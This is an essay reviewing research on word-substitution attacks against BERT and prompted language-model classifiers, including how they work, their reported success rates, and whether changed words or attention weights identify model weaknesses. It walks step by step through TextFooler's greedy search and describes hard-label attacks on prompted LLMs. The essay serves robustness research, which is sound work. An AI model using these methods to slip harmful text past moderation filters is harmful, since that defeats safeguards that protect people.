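# Whether the words that fool a self-attention model reveal its weaknesses

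## Self-attention models and attacks that change words

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a customer review. Many classifiers built since 2018 use self-attention, a method in which the numbers representing each word depend on all the other words in the text. The best known use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers train further for each task. These classifiers are often more than 90% accurate, but changing one or two words in a text can make them mislabel it.

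Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) give an example in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*. BERT correctly labelled "I truly enjoyed my visit here", a sentence from the review site Yelp, as positive. When a search program replaced "enjoyed" with "jammed", BERT labelled the sentence negative, although the new wording is strange but hardly a complaint.

The mistake might come from how BERT handles "enjoyed", "jammed", or "jammed" next to "visit", or it might only reflect the order in which the program tried its options. The changed words from a few hundred such cases can therefore look like a list of the model's faults without being one. Whether the words that fool a self-attention model show where it is weak depends on what the model computes and how the attack picks its words.

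### What a self-attention model computes

BERT first looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each word, or for each piece of a rare word. In the base version each vector has 768 numbers, and training has adjusted them so that words with similar uses tend to have similar vectors. BERT then adds a second vector for the word's position in the sentence, since otherwise "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would come out the same. At this point the vector for "visit" is the same whether the word before it is "enjoyed" or "jammed". The next step brings in the context, meaning all the other words in the text.

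Each position i has a vector x_i. A self-attention layer multiplies x_i by three learned matrices to produce a query vector q_i, a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i. The queries and keys determine how much each position takes from the value vectors of the other positions.

For a pair of positions i and j, the layer multiplies the query of i with the key of j, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This is the dot product, and it is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. Dividing by the square root of d, the number of entries in a query, keeps the result from growing merely because the vectors are long:

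s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

The number s_ij is the attention score. It can be anything, positive or negative, so the layer next applies the softmax function, which turns the scores from one position into positive shares that sum to one:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + exp(s_i2) + … + exp(s_in))

These shares are the attention weights. Suppose a text has three words, and the scores from the first position are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A score one point higher gives a weight about 2.7 times as large. Each weight depends on all the scores, because they all appear in the denominator.

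The output for position i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight:

z_i = a_i1 v_1 + a_i2 v_2 + … + a_in v_n

In the three-word text, the first position receives 67% of its own value vector, 24% of the second word's and 9% of the third's. The layer adds the result to the position's existing vector and passes the sum through a small conventional neural network, separately for each position.

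A head is one set of query, key and value tables. BERT runs several heads side by side in each layer, then joins their outputs. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) attacked the base version, which has 12 heads in each of 12 layers and about 110 million learned numbers. One sentence therefore produces 144 tables of attention weights. From the second layer on, the vectors being compared already contain information from the whole text, so the vector at the position of "visit" only loosely represents that word.

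BERT puts an extra marker at the front of every text, and the marker's vector after BERT's last layer represents the whole text. A small classification layer on top turns that vector into a score for each label, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The label with the highest probability is the prediction.

### Margin, flip and the usual tasks

The predicted label does not show how close the call was. The margin does: it is the model's score for the correct label minus its score for the strongest wrong label. Writing F_y(x) for the score that text x receives for its correct label y,

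margin(x) = F_y(x) − (the largest F_y'(x) among the wrong labels y')

The margin is the probability a model gives the correct label minus the probability it gives the wrong one. If a review is positive and the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.96 and "negative" 0.04, the margin is 0.92. When the margin falls below zero, the predicted label flips from right to wrong. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that lowers a weighted sum of these margins across several models. Computing the margin from the raw scores before the softmax, instead of from probabilities, changes its size but never its sign.

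Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of task. In sentiment classification, the model labels a text as positive or negative. In textual entailment, it receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open ("neutral"). Five datasets recur, and their average lengths below come from Jin and colleagues, except for SST-2, which comes from *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026).

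| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Customer reviews; one or two stars count as negative, four or five as positive | positive, negative | 152 words |
| MR | Single sentences from movie reviews | positive, negative | 20 words |
| SST-2 | The two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), also from movie reviews | positive, negative | 8 words |
| SNLI | Sentence pairs based on image captions | entailment, contradiction, neutral | 8 words |
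| MultiNLI | Sentence pairs from transcribed speech, fiction, government reports and other genres | entailment, contradiction, neutral | 11 words |

The same kind of change also fools entailment models. In one MultiNLI pair that Hsieh and colleagues attacked, one text describes a girl looking at someone and passing her hand across her forehead, and the other reads "The girl looked at him with great interest". The correct label is neutral. Replacing "great" with "vast" changed BERT's label to contradiction.

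### The four parts of an attack

A substitution replaces one word in a text with another. An attack succeeds if one or more substitutions make the model choose a wrong label even though the text should keep its original label. The changed words are those that differ between the original text and the attacked text. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) divides any such attack into four parts.

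The goal says what counts as success. For a classifier this is normally any flip, whichever wrong label comes out.

The allowed substitutions are the words an attack may put in place of each original word. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) defines a set for each position, containing the original word and some similar ones, and lets the attacker choose freely at every position at once. The number of possible texts therefore grows exponentially with the text's length. With T replacements for each of W words, there are (T+1)^W − 1 altered texts, which is more than 17 billion for six words with fifty replacements each. For the much longer movie reviews in another dataset, IMDB, Jia and colleagues report a median of 10^31 possible texts, with far fewer replacements per word.

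Constraints are meant to preserve the text's meaning, and with it the correct label. Hsieh and colleagues point out that a search that ignores meaning will sometimes turn "this is a good restaurant" into "this is a bad restaurant", in which case the model's new label is correct. Typical constraints require the replacement to be the same part of speech as the original and the new sentence to be close to the old one according to a second model that measures similarity of meaning. An attack counts as successful only if a human reader would still give the text its original label. The constraints only approximate this, because no program checks how a human would label the text.

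The last part is the search, the procedure that looks for a flip among the texts that the other parts permit. There are too many of these texts to try them all, so every practical search tries only some.

An attack's success rate depends heavily on which word replacements it is allowed to make, as well as on the model. Yoo and colleagues ran one search procedure against BERT on Yelp reviews and varied only the source of replacements and the constraints that went with it. Attacks succeeded 34% of the time with near neighbours in a space of word vectors, 54% with WordNet, a dictionary of synonyms, and 92% with HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into smaller units.

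### Greedy search with word importance ranking

The best-known procedure is TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues introduced. It needs only the label and scores that the model returns for each text submitted, not access to the model's internals. (Each submission is called a query, which is unrelated to the query vectors above.) Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the sentence "The soup was great and the staff friendly" a score of 0.96 for "positive". All the numbers in this example are invented.

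TextFooler first builds a word importance ranking, an ordering of the words by how much the model's output moves when each alone is removed. It deletes one word, submits what remains, notes the fall in the score for the correct label, puts the word back and goes on to the next. If a deletion happens to flip the label by itself, the rise in the score of the new label counts towards the word's importance as well. TextFooler then drops stop words such as "the" and "and", whose replacement would wreck the grammar. That leaves four candidates:

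| Deleted word | Score for "positive" without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| great | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| friendly | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| staff | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| soup | 0.95 | 0.01 |

In the second stage, TextFooler works down this list. For "great", it collects up to fifty of the nearest words in a space of word vectors designed to place synonyms close together. It keeps only those with the same part of speech, tries each in the sentence, and uses a separate sentence-comparison model to discard any that change the meaning too much. Suppose three words remain, and the sentence scores 0.95 with "terrific", 0.90 with "tremendous" and 0.62 with "whopping". None of them flips the label, so TextFooler picks the word with the lowest score. The sentence is now "The soup was whopping and the staff friendly", and the margin has dropped from 0.92 to 0.24.

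TextFooler next tries replacing "friendly" in the already modified sentence. "Cordial" gives a score of 0.58, "amicable" 0.47 and "affable" 0.44. Because the last two flip the label, TextFooler switches rules and picks whichever of them keeps the sentence closest in meaning to the original, regardless of score. If that is "amicable", the attack ends after changing two words, and the final sentence, "The soup was whopping and the staff amicable", has a margin of −0.06. TextFooler doesn't try replacing "staff" or "soup".

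The search is called "greedy" because it settles one position at a time, takes the best available option and never goes back. The ranking is also fixed at the start, based on how deletions affect the original sentence, but every substitution after the first is made in a sentence that has already changed.

The procedure takes little computation, and it sharply reduced the accuracy of the models of its day. Jin and colleagues lowered BERT's accuracy on Yelp from 97.0% to 6.6% by changing 14% of the words on average, using 827 queries per review. On MR, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% with 17% of the words changed and 166 queries.

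### Present-day language models as classifiers

Most word-substitution experiments between 2018 and 2024 used models of BERT's size. Larger language models such as Llama or GPT consist of the same parts, but each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, and the top layer scores every entry in a large vocabulary instead of two or three labels. To use such a model as a classifier, one can describe the task in the prompt. Liang and colleagues instructed theirs to determine whether a sentence was negative or positive and to answer only with 0 or 1. The margin is then the score of the right digit minus the score of the wrong one.

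Commercial services often return only the label, without the scores TextFooler needs to rank words. Attacks for this "hard-label" setting have to work from the label alone or find a substitute for the scores. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, built a substitute by having Llama-3-8B make twenty guesses at a text's label and then rate its confidence in each, on a five-step scale from "lowest" to "highest". They combined the answers into a score.

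One SST-2 sentence, which calls a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women", shows the result step by step. The score for "negative" started at 0.13. Replacing "refreshingly" with "blithely" raised it to 0.33, and replacing "look" with "heed" then raised it to 0.78 and flipped the label. Formento and colleagues let the search change three more words, which raised the score to 0.97 and left the phrase as "a blithely deeply heed at young women". They count every version of the sentence as positive, which is questionable for the last one.

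With at most five changed words, this attack succeeded on about 20% of SST-2 texts. Other recent figures are much higher. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, attacked a small model of OpenAI's GPT-4o family with 50 queries per text on MR and 200 on Yelp, while Liang and colleagues allowed 100 queries on both:

| Attack | Model | Success on MR | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | BERT | 91% | 97% |
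| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4o family, prompted | about 71% | about 51% |
| Liang and colleagues | BERT | 48% | 10% |
| Liang and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B, prompted | 62% | 40% |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B, prompted | 44% | 16% |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B, fine-tuned | 32% | 4% |

This section reports both 97% and 10% for BERT on Yelp, and much of the gap comes from what each attack permits. Guo and colleagues swap random words for synonyms until the label flips, then restore as many of the original words as they can. Against the GPT-4o model, about a fifth of the words stayed changed, or about four words in a typical MR sentence. Liang and colleagues' successful attacks changed around 6% of an MR sentence, or about one word.

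Comparisons between models are fairer within a single attack. The GPT-4o model was harder to fool than BERT, and Liu and colleagues found the same pattern on Yelp, where their attack succeeded 93% of the time against BERT and between 64% and 73% of the time against Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. But size does not fully explain how easily a model is fooled. Among the models Liang and colleagues tested, further training on the task made Qwen2.5 considerably harder to fool, while the prompted Gemma did worse than the much smaller BERT. All of these are small or older models, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

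The highest success rates are probably inflated too. Guo and colleagues showed ten volunteers fifty of the MR sentences that they had altered to fool BERT, and the volunteers gave the original label only 70% of the time. Some of that gap is ordinary disagreement about what a reviewer meant. But in a similar check using GPT-4o, the model labelled 91.5% of the original sentences correctly and only 66% of the altered ones. GPT-4o is open to the same attacks, so its labels are imperfect evidence. Even so, a fair share of the changed predictions on MR probably came from sentences whose meaning had changed, and those are not successful attacks.

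## What a successful attack is taken to show

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a successful attack. BERT correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but labelled it positive when "films" replaced "film". The grammar is slightly worse, but no reader would take the new sentence for praise.

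It is natural to say that BERT is vulnerable here, but that could mean at least four things:

| Claim | What it means in the example |
|---|---|
| The text can be flipped | Some permitted change to this sentence makes BERT mislabel it |
| The word is weak in this text | BERT's handling of "film" is what makes this sentence easy to flip |
| The substitution is dangerous across texts | Replacing "film" with "films" flips many other reviews too |
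| A component is at fault | An identifiable part of BERT, such as the vector for "films" or one attention head, causes the error |

The attack proves only that BERT's prediction for this text can be flipped. BERT's margin may already have been close to zero, in which case changing "buy" or "soundtrack" might have worked just as well as changing "film". One sentence also can't show how "films" affects predictions for other reviews. Nor does the attack identify the component responsible, because attention spreads the influence of "films" to every position, and the error could arise almost anywhere in BERT's 12 layers.

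Adding training examples that contain "films" might help fix the model if the word causes trouble in many reviews, but it probably won't if the sentence merely had a small margin.

### The premises behind a list of weak words

Reading the changed words as a list of the model's weak points takes four premises:

1. The attacked text still has its original label.
2. The effect of the change holds in other texts.
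3. The search changed only words that the flip needed.
4. Each word's effect can be stated separately.

If the true label has changed, the model may not have made an error. If the effect disappears in other texts, the list of changed words describes one sentence and not the model. A search can also keep changes that had no effect, and when it takes two changes together to flip the prediction, it is unclear how much each contributed. A one-word attack such as "films" avoids these last two problems, but it remains uncertain whether the true label changed and whether the word has the same effect in other texts.

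### The case for learning from attacks

Attacks have worked well as a debugging tool. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) used machine translation to paraphrase texts and kept the paraphrases that changed a model's answer. They then derived simple replacement rules from these paraphrases and counted how many correct answers each rule flipped. For a movie-review classifier, replacing "movie" with "film" flipped 2% of the correct answers, and replacing "is" with "was" flipped 4%.

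Ribeiro and colleagues then repaired the fault. When they applied 16 rules that people had accepted as preserving meaning to sentences the classifier had labeled correctly, it made errors 12.6% of the time. After they retrained it on examples altered by the same rules, that rate fell to 3.4%, while the error rate on ordinary reviews barely changed (22.1% before, 21.3% after). A fault that recurs across texts and shrinks after a targeted repair is hard to dismiss as an accident of the search. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for explaining language models, accordingly treats such rules as a form of explanation.

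But this success depended on work that an ordinary attack leaves out. Ribeiro and colleagues tried each rule on a whole dataset and had people check whether it preserved meaning. The check was needed, since experts accepted about 17 of 20 proposed rules for movie reviews but only about 9 of 20 for a model that answers questions about images. In addition, the review classifier was fastText, which averages the vectors of words and word pairs, so a word's contribution varies much less from text to text than it does under self-attention.

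The other defence comes from security, where a single successful attack can do enough harm to matter. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and alters the video until an automatic copyright filter misses it. The streamer needs only one version to get through and doesn't care why it does. Similarly, a reworded threat that gets past a moderation filter does harm even if the same rewording would fail on every other threat.

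This is a good reason to take flips seriously, but it only concerns the claim that the text can be flipped, and gives no reason to blame a particular word. Gilmer and colleagues also criticize research that limits attackers to small changes, because real attackers often have more freedom. For example, people who pirate a televised fight crop the picture or re-film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it. Even these attackers have to preserve the content, which here is the fight itself.

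### Whether the replacements are synonyms

Attack programs mostly assume that altering a text preserves its content. Yoo and colleagues state that their searches score each altered text on the assumption that its true label has not changed.

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined the replacements one by one. They began with PWWS, an attack that takes its replacements from WordNet, using texts that had fooled a BERT model trained to sort news by topic. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS pools them. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, so "commend" would be a fair replacement. But PWWS can also choose "urge", which belongs to another sense.

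Of 26,600 replaced words, 75.4% were such mismatches, synonyms of the original word in the wrong sense. Another 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense, and about 3.8% were other forms of the same word. The word vectors that TextFooler uses were no better as a source of synonyms. Among the 30 nearest neighbours of a word, Chiang and Lee found on average 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in the wrong one. About 27 of the 30 were not synonyms, antonyms or forms of the original word.

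These figures probably overstate how much the replacements affect the label. A program guessed the sense of each word, and such programs make mistakes. A replacement can also leave the label unchanged without being a synonym, as "films" does.

Chiang and Lee also tested three of the automatic filters that attacks use as constraints:

- **Similarity of word vectors** separated synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly. It was poor at telling synonyms in the right sense from those in the wrong one, scoring 0.627 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfection 1.
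- **Sentence-comparison models** gave a text about the same similarity score whether synonyms or antonyms had replaced its words. Even with random common words put in, the score stayed above roughly 0.80, and attacks often set their threshold at around 0.85 or lower.
- **A grammar checker**, LanguageTool, reported 0.97 errors per text after Chiang and Lee had put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each.

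Stricter filters do help, but few attacks get through them. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the changes preserved a text's meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28, and an attack based on a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70, where 4 means "agree". Morris and colleagues then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added LanguageTool. The average rating rose to about 4, and the success rate against BERT collapsed:

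| Dataset | TextFooler | TextFooler with stricter filters |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The "films" attack came from this stricter version and is typical of the attacks that remain. Different forms of a word have very similar vectors, so they are more likely to pass a high similarity threshold, and LanguageTool misses many of the resulting grammatical errors.

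The share of texts with a valid attack may be higher than 5% to 15%, because strict filters throw out good replacements along with bad ones. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, found that people accepted some substitutions that fell well below the filters' thresholds.

### Whether readers still give the original label

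Hauser and colleagues nevertheless reached the bleakest estimate of all, that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning. They showed people individual substitutions with a few words of context and asked whether the meaning survived. For TextFooler, 24% of the substitutions scored above 5 on a scale of 1 to 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree". An attack counted as valid only if every substitution in it was valid. If q is the share of valid substitutions and p(i) the share of attacks that change i words, then

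share of valid attacks ≈ p(1)·q + p(2)·q² + p(3)·q³ + …

With q at 0.24, a one-word attack has a 24% chance of being valid, a two-word attack about 6% and a three-word attack about 1.4%. The formula assumes that the substitutions are independent. Hauser and colleagues admit they aren't, but argue that the error makes their estimate too generous. The larger problem is that the formula measures whether an attack preserves the meaning, not whether it preserves the label. "The soup was whopping" doesn't mean "The soup was great", but many readers would still call the review positive.

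Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested whether people still give attacked texts their original label. They collected texts of at most 50 words with which nine attacks had fooled DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and had 378 people label them as positive or negative without seeing the originals. People gave the original label to 71.9% of the attacked texts and 88.8% of unaltered ones. The figure was 55.4% for two of the attacks, BAE and CLARE, little better than the 50% expected from guessing, while four others, including TextFooler, showed no significant difference from unaltered texts.

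So TextFooler does well in one study and terribly in another, and most of the gap comes from the question:

| Study | What people judged | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Whether the two texts are similar | 0.91 on MR, where 1 is similar and 0 dissimilar |
| Morris and colleagues | Whether the changes preserve meaning | 3.28 out of 5 |
| Hauser and colleagues | Whether one substitution preserves meaning | 24% of substitutions above "somewhat agree" |
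| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Whether the altered text is positive or negative | 85.9% given the original label |

Morris and colleagues point out that people may call two texts similar just because most of the words match, which would inflate the result Jin and colleagues reported. The label question is the right test of the first premise, and TextFooler does fairly well on it for short reviews.

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a set of test texts from many attacks and reported that about 90% of the attacked texts were invalid or ambiguous. That figure is a misleading measure of how many texts lost their original label, because automatic filters had already removed 60% to 80% of the texts for failing to fool other models or changing too many words. Of the rest, 30% to 40% were removed because fewer than four of five annotators agreed on a label, and another 20%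 to 30% because the annotators agreed on a different label from the original.

*Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on language models that review scientific papers, found that even readers who knew about the attack had trouble locating the synonym replacements. However, a replacement that is hard to spot can still change the meaning of the text.

The newest checks suggest that longer texts keep their labels better. Guo and colleagues found low figures on MR, but on Yelp GPT-4o gave the original label to 94.7% of the reviews altered by their attack, compared with 98.4% of the unaltered ones. On IMDB, ten volunteers gave the original label 90.6% of the time. A long review usually repeats its opinion, so a few odd words are less likely to reverse it. But longer texts do not always keep their labels. For HLA, another attack in the same comparison, the volunteers gave the original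 label only 64.4% of the time on IMDB.

These checks used texts that had fooled BERT. Against the GPT-4o family model, the same attack changed 22% of the words in a Yelp review, compared with 8% against BERT, so the original labels may be less reliable for those texts. However, Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of changed words and whether people kept the label.

I would also expect a larger share of successes to be invalid as models improve, because an attack keeps only the changes that flip the model's prediction, and a good model's prediction should flip when the true label changes. Suppose that 10 of 100 permitted changes alter the true label. The model correctly flips on 9 of these and wrongly flips on 5 of the 90 harmless changes. Then 9 of the 14 "successes" are invalid, even though 90% of the permitted changes were harmless. If a better model still flips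 on those 9 but wrongly flips on only one harmless change, 9 of its 10 "successes" are invalid.

*Double Perturbation* (2021) contains some evidence of this selection. It describes a search near an original text for vulnerable texts, in which a synonym substitution flips the model's prediction. Annotators' sentiment labels stayed the same after the substitution in 85% of the original texts but only 71% of the vulnerable ones. The vulnerable texts already contained other changes, which may explain part of the difference.

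### When the new label is correct

One review in MR praises a film as "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's label changed from positive to negative. Morris and colleagues list this as a failure to preserve meaning. "Baffling" and "sappy" are criticisms, so a careful reader might well choose "negative" too. The attack still counts as a success because the program compares BERT's new label with the old one.

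If BERT had kept predicting "positive", the attack would have failed and BERT would have looked robust, even though it had missed two criticisms. A model that ignored adjectives entirely would look even more robust.

Invalid attacks are especially bad for a list of weak words. Replacing the words that carry the sentiment most easily changes the true label, so these attacks tend to add words that a good classifier should rely on. The attack would list "riveting" and "romantic", for example, even though the change in BERT's prediction suggests that it was relying on them appropriately.

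The same mistake can also harm training. When Morris and colleagues added 7,382 texts altered by TextFooler to BERT's training data for MR, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell slightly. Adding the 825 texts from the stricter version raised it slightly. The effects were small and the two sets differed greatly in size, but we would expect these results if many of TextFooler's texts had the wrong label.

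## Whether attention weights mark the weak words

Even when an attack preserves the true label, it is unclear which words caused the error, because the search chose what to change. Attention weights seem to offer a more direct way to find these words, since a self-attention model's prediction might depend mostly on the words with the highest weights. Changing those words might then flip the prediction most easily.

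### Attacks that follow the attention weights

Hsieh and colleagues tested this idea on Yelp and MultiNLI, using samples of 100 texts that all their models had classified correctly. Each attack could change only one word per text. One attack picked the word with the highest attention weight, and another picked the word with the lowest. A greedy search blanked out each word in turn to rank the words by importance, then picked the top one. All three then replaced the chosen word with random words from the vocabulary until the label flipped.

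The targets were BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of model that reads a text one word at a time. The LSTM had a single attention layer just before its final classification.

| Word the attack picked | LSTM, Yelp | BERT, Yelp | LSTM, MultiNLI | BERT, MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attention weight | 62% | 17% | 78% | 54% |
| Lowest attention weight | 16% | 11% | 57% | 53% |
| Greedy search | 79% | 52% | 95% | 75% |

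The LSTM's attention weights were a fair guide to its weak words on Yelp, where attacking the word with the highest weight succeeded almost four times as often as attacking the word with the lowest. BERT's weights were a poor guide, as the two attacks differed by only six texts out of a hundred on Yelp, which may be chance, and by one on MultiNLI. BERT did have weak words. Greedy search flipped its prediction on 52 of the Yelp reviews by changing a single word, while attacking the word with the highest weight flipped only 17.

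BERT's pre-training on general text doesn't explain this. Hsieh and colleagues also attacked a smaller, three-layer BERT that had learned only the Yelp task. Attacks succeeded 35% of the time when they targeted the word with the highest attention weight, 32% when they targeted the word with the lowest, and 53% when they used greedy search.

Hsieh and colleagues did not run the most useful comparison, an equally thorough search at a random position. Their random attack succeeded less than 1% of the time against BERT on Yelp, but it made only one random replacement per attempt. An attack that keeps trying words until one works will do better. The lowest-weight attack is therefore the closest to a fair baseline, and against BERT the highest-weight attack barely beats it.

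These results also concern only one way of summarising BERT's attention. For a text with 20 positions, BERT's 144 attention tables contain 57,600 weights, which the attack must reduce to one number per word. Hsieh and colleagues averaged the 12 heads of the first layer. When they tried the last layer instead, the success rate stayed below 10%. They did not test single heads or the ten layers in between, so those may contain a better guide to the weak words.

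Some of the flips were probably not errors. Hsieh and colleagues asked people to label Yelp reviews altered by a version of the greedy search that also tried to preserve meaning. The raters gave the original label to only 68.8% of the texts that had fooled BERT. The figure for the LSTM was 52.1%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

The attacks guided by attention had no such check, and the problem could be worse for them. In "I truly enjoyed my visit here", more than half of the LSTM's attention falls on "enjoyed", and a random replacement for that word can easily remove the praise. Part of the LSTM's 62% may therefore reflect how well its attention finds the words that carry the opinion, which is not a weakness.

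### A flipped label with steady weights

Hsieh and colleagues give BERT's weights for this sentence before and after "jammed" replaced "enjoyed":

| Word | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.066 | 0.061 |
| truly | 0.228 | 0.238 |
| enjoyed → jammed | 0.126 | 0.133 |
| my | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| visit | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| here | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The weights don't add up to one, presumably because the markers that BERT adds to the text receive the rest. No weight changed by more than 0.01, even though the label flipped. An attack that targeted the word with the highest weight would have changed "truly" instead.

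The LSTM's attention shifted much more than BERT's. When the greedy attack fooled the LSTM by replacing "my" with "cello", the weight on "enjoyed" fell from 0.528 to 0.309 and the weight on "visit" rose from 0.090 to 0.267. Hsieh and colleagues treat BERT's steadier attention as a sign of robustness, and prove that, under simplifying assumptions, changing one word should strongly affect only a few attention scores. But BERT's label also flipped, despite its steadier weights.

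The weights can stay put because a word also acts through its value vector, which the layer multiplies by the weight. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that each value is a single number, and that positive numbers favour the label "positive". Let "enjoyed" have a value of 2.0 and "jammed" a value of −1.5. (Both numbers are invented, but the weights are the real ones.) Then the word's contribution changes from

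0.126 × 2.0 = 0.252

to

0.133 × (−1.5) = −0.200

This is a fall of about 0.45. It would still have been 0.44 if the weight had stayed at exactly 0.126, so the new value accounts for about 98% of the fall. Someone looking only at the weights would see almost no change.

Yu and Ha (2026) make the same distinction in *Warranted Attention*. A weight determines how much a position reads from an item, but whether that helps the prediction depends on the value, the other items and the later layers. They added a learned gate that can shrink each weighted value before the model adds them up. In a question-answering task, the gates let through 89% of the contribution from passages that supported the answer, but only about half from irrelevant ones. But the gates only slightly improved a score for ranking the supporting passages, from 0.911 to 0.914.

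The "jammed" example is only one sentence, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Hsieh and colleagues found that, across the greedy attacks on Yelp, changing one word shifted BERT's vectors by an average of 56% of their length. *Adversarial Self-Attention for Language Understanding* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) found that two training methods that deliberately disturb the word vectors hardly changed BERT's attention patterns.

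An average can also hide changes in individual heads. If the weights for "jammed" are averages over 12 heads, as in the attacks, the rise of 0.007 could have come from one head's weight rising by 0.084 while the other eleven stayed the same.

### Whether attention explains predictions

Researchers had already disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Many had highlighted the words with high attention weights and presented them as the reasons for a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this by comparing the weights with the effect of leaving out each word in turn. TextFooler ranks words in essentially the same way, by leaving each one out, before it attacks.

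They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs. For an LSTM with one attention layer, τ averaged about 0.33 on SST and 0.30 on IMDB. Attention therefore ordered about two thirds of the pairs the same way as leaving words out did, compared with half by chance, so an attacker who followed the weights would often start with the wrong word.

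Jain and Wallace acknowledge that leaving out words is also an imperfect measure of importance. But on most datasets it agreed considerably better with a third measure, based on gradients, than with attention. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as a word's vector changes.

The agreement seems to be weak mainly because the LSTM's vectors, like those in BERT's later layers, already mix in information from other words. A high weight on a position may therefore not be a high weight on the word there. When Jain and Wallace used a simple model that processes each word separately, the average τ between attention and gradients on SST rose from about 0.39 to 0.69.

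Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, found the same pattern by erasing weights. They set the highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the predicted label changed, and they did the same with a random weight. In models that weigh the sentences of a document, 84% to 90% of documents kept their label in both tests. In only about 8% to 12%, the label changed when they erased the highest weight but not when they erased the random one.

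They then erased weights one at a time, in the order given by different rankings, until the label changed. In every model that mixed in context, the number of texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than the attention ranking was at least 1.6 times the number where it needed more. In models without such mixing, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better.

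BERT mixes context in every layer, so its attention weights should be even harder to trace back to words. Serrano and Smith did not test this, and they warn that multi-head self-attention may behave differently. Hsieh and colleagues' results fit the prediction, but their attack used the first layer, where BERT has mixed the least context.

Much of the controversy concerned a second experiment by Jain and Wallace. They kept a trained model's parameters fixed and looked for very different attention weights that produced the same prediction. In a review that ends by calling a film a waste of time, the original weights emphasised "waste". Jain and Wallace found weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the model's score stayed at 0.01, firmly negative. They argued that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

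Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace's test is too permissive. The model learned its attention weights together with its other parameters, and choosing new weights separately for each text allows combinations that perhaps no trained model would produce. They also pointed out that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. They then trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention and partly succeeded, but the weights could not differ as much as in Jain and Wallace's test.

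This objection is fair, but it does little to support using attention to find weak words. The weights would have to match the effect of changing each word, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept Jain and Wallace's evidence that they match it poorly.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's best evidence for attention comes from giving the LSTM's attention weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On IMDB, the network's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) rose from 0.863 with equal weights for all words to 0.905 with the LSTM's weights. On SST the gain was smaller, from 0.812 to 0.824. They conclude that the weights capture some importance that does not depend on the particular model. This helps show which words matter for the task, but it isn't evidence that the weights identify a particular model's faults.

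*A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) describes an attack on BERT on Yelp that used attention weights from a separate network trained on IMDB. Changing words in random order succeeded 87.3% of the time and altered 15% of the words. Using the weights to choose the order raised success to 91.0% and reduced the altered words to 11%. The weights helped the attack, but they can't have identified anything peculiar to BERT, because the network that produced them had no access to BERT and was not trained on Yelp reviews.

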